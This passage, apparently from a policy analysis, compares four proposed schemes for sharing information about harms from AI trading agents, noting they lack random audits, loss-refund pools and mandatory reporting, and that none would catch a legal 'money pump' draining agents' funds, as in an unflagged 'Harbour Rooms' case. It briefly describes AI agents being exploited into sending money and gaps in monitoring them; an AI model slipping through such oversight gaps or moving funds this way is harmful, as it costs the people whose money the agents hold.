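| AI information sharing centre (proposed) | Attacks on AI developers | Not specified | Strengthen their own defences |

The descriptions of these four schemes don't mention random audits, a pool that refunds losses, or a rule that members must report what they find. Without random audits, the schemes depend on somebody noticing the harm first. None covers a legal money pump. Robinhood is a possible starting point because it takes part in Beacon and its customers already run many trading agents on its platform. But Beacon would help those customers only if their agents sent money to an address that an investigator had already tied to a crime, and nobody would have flagged Harbour Rooms.
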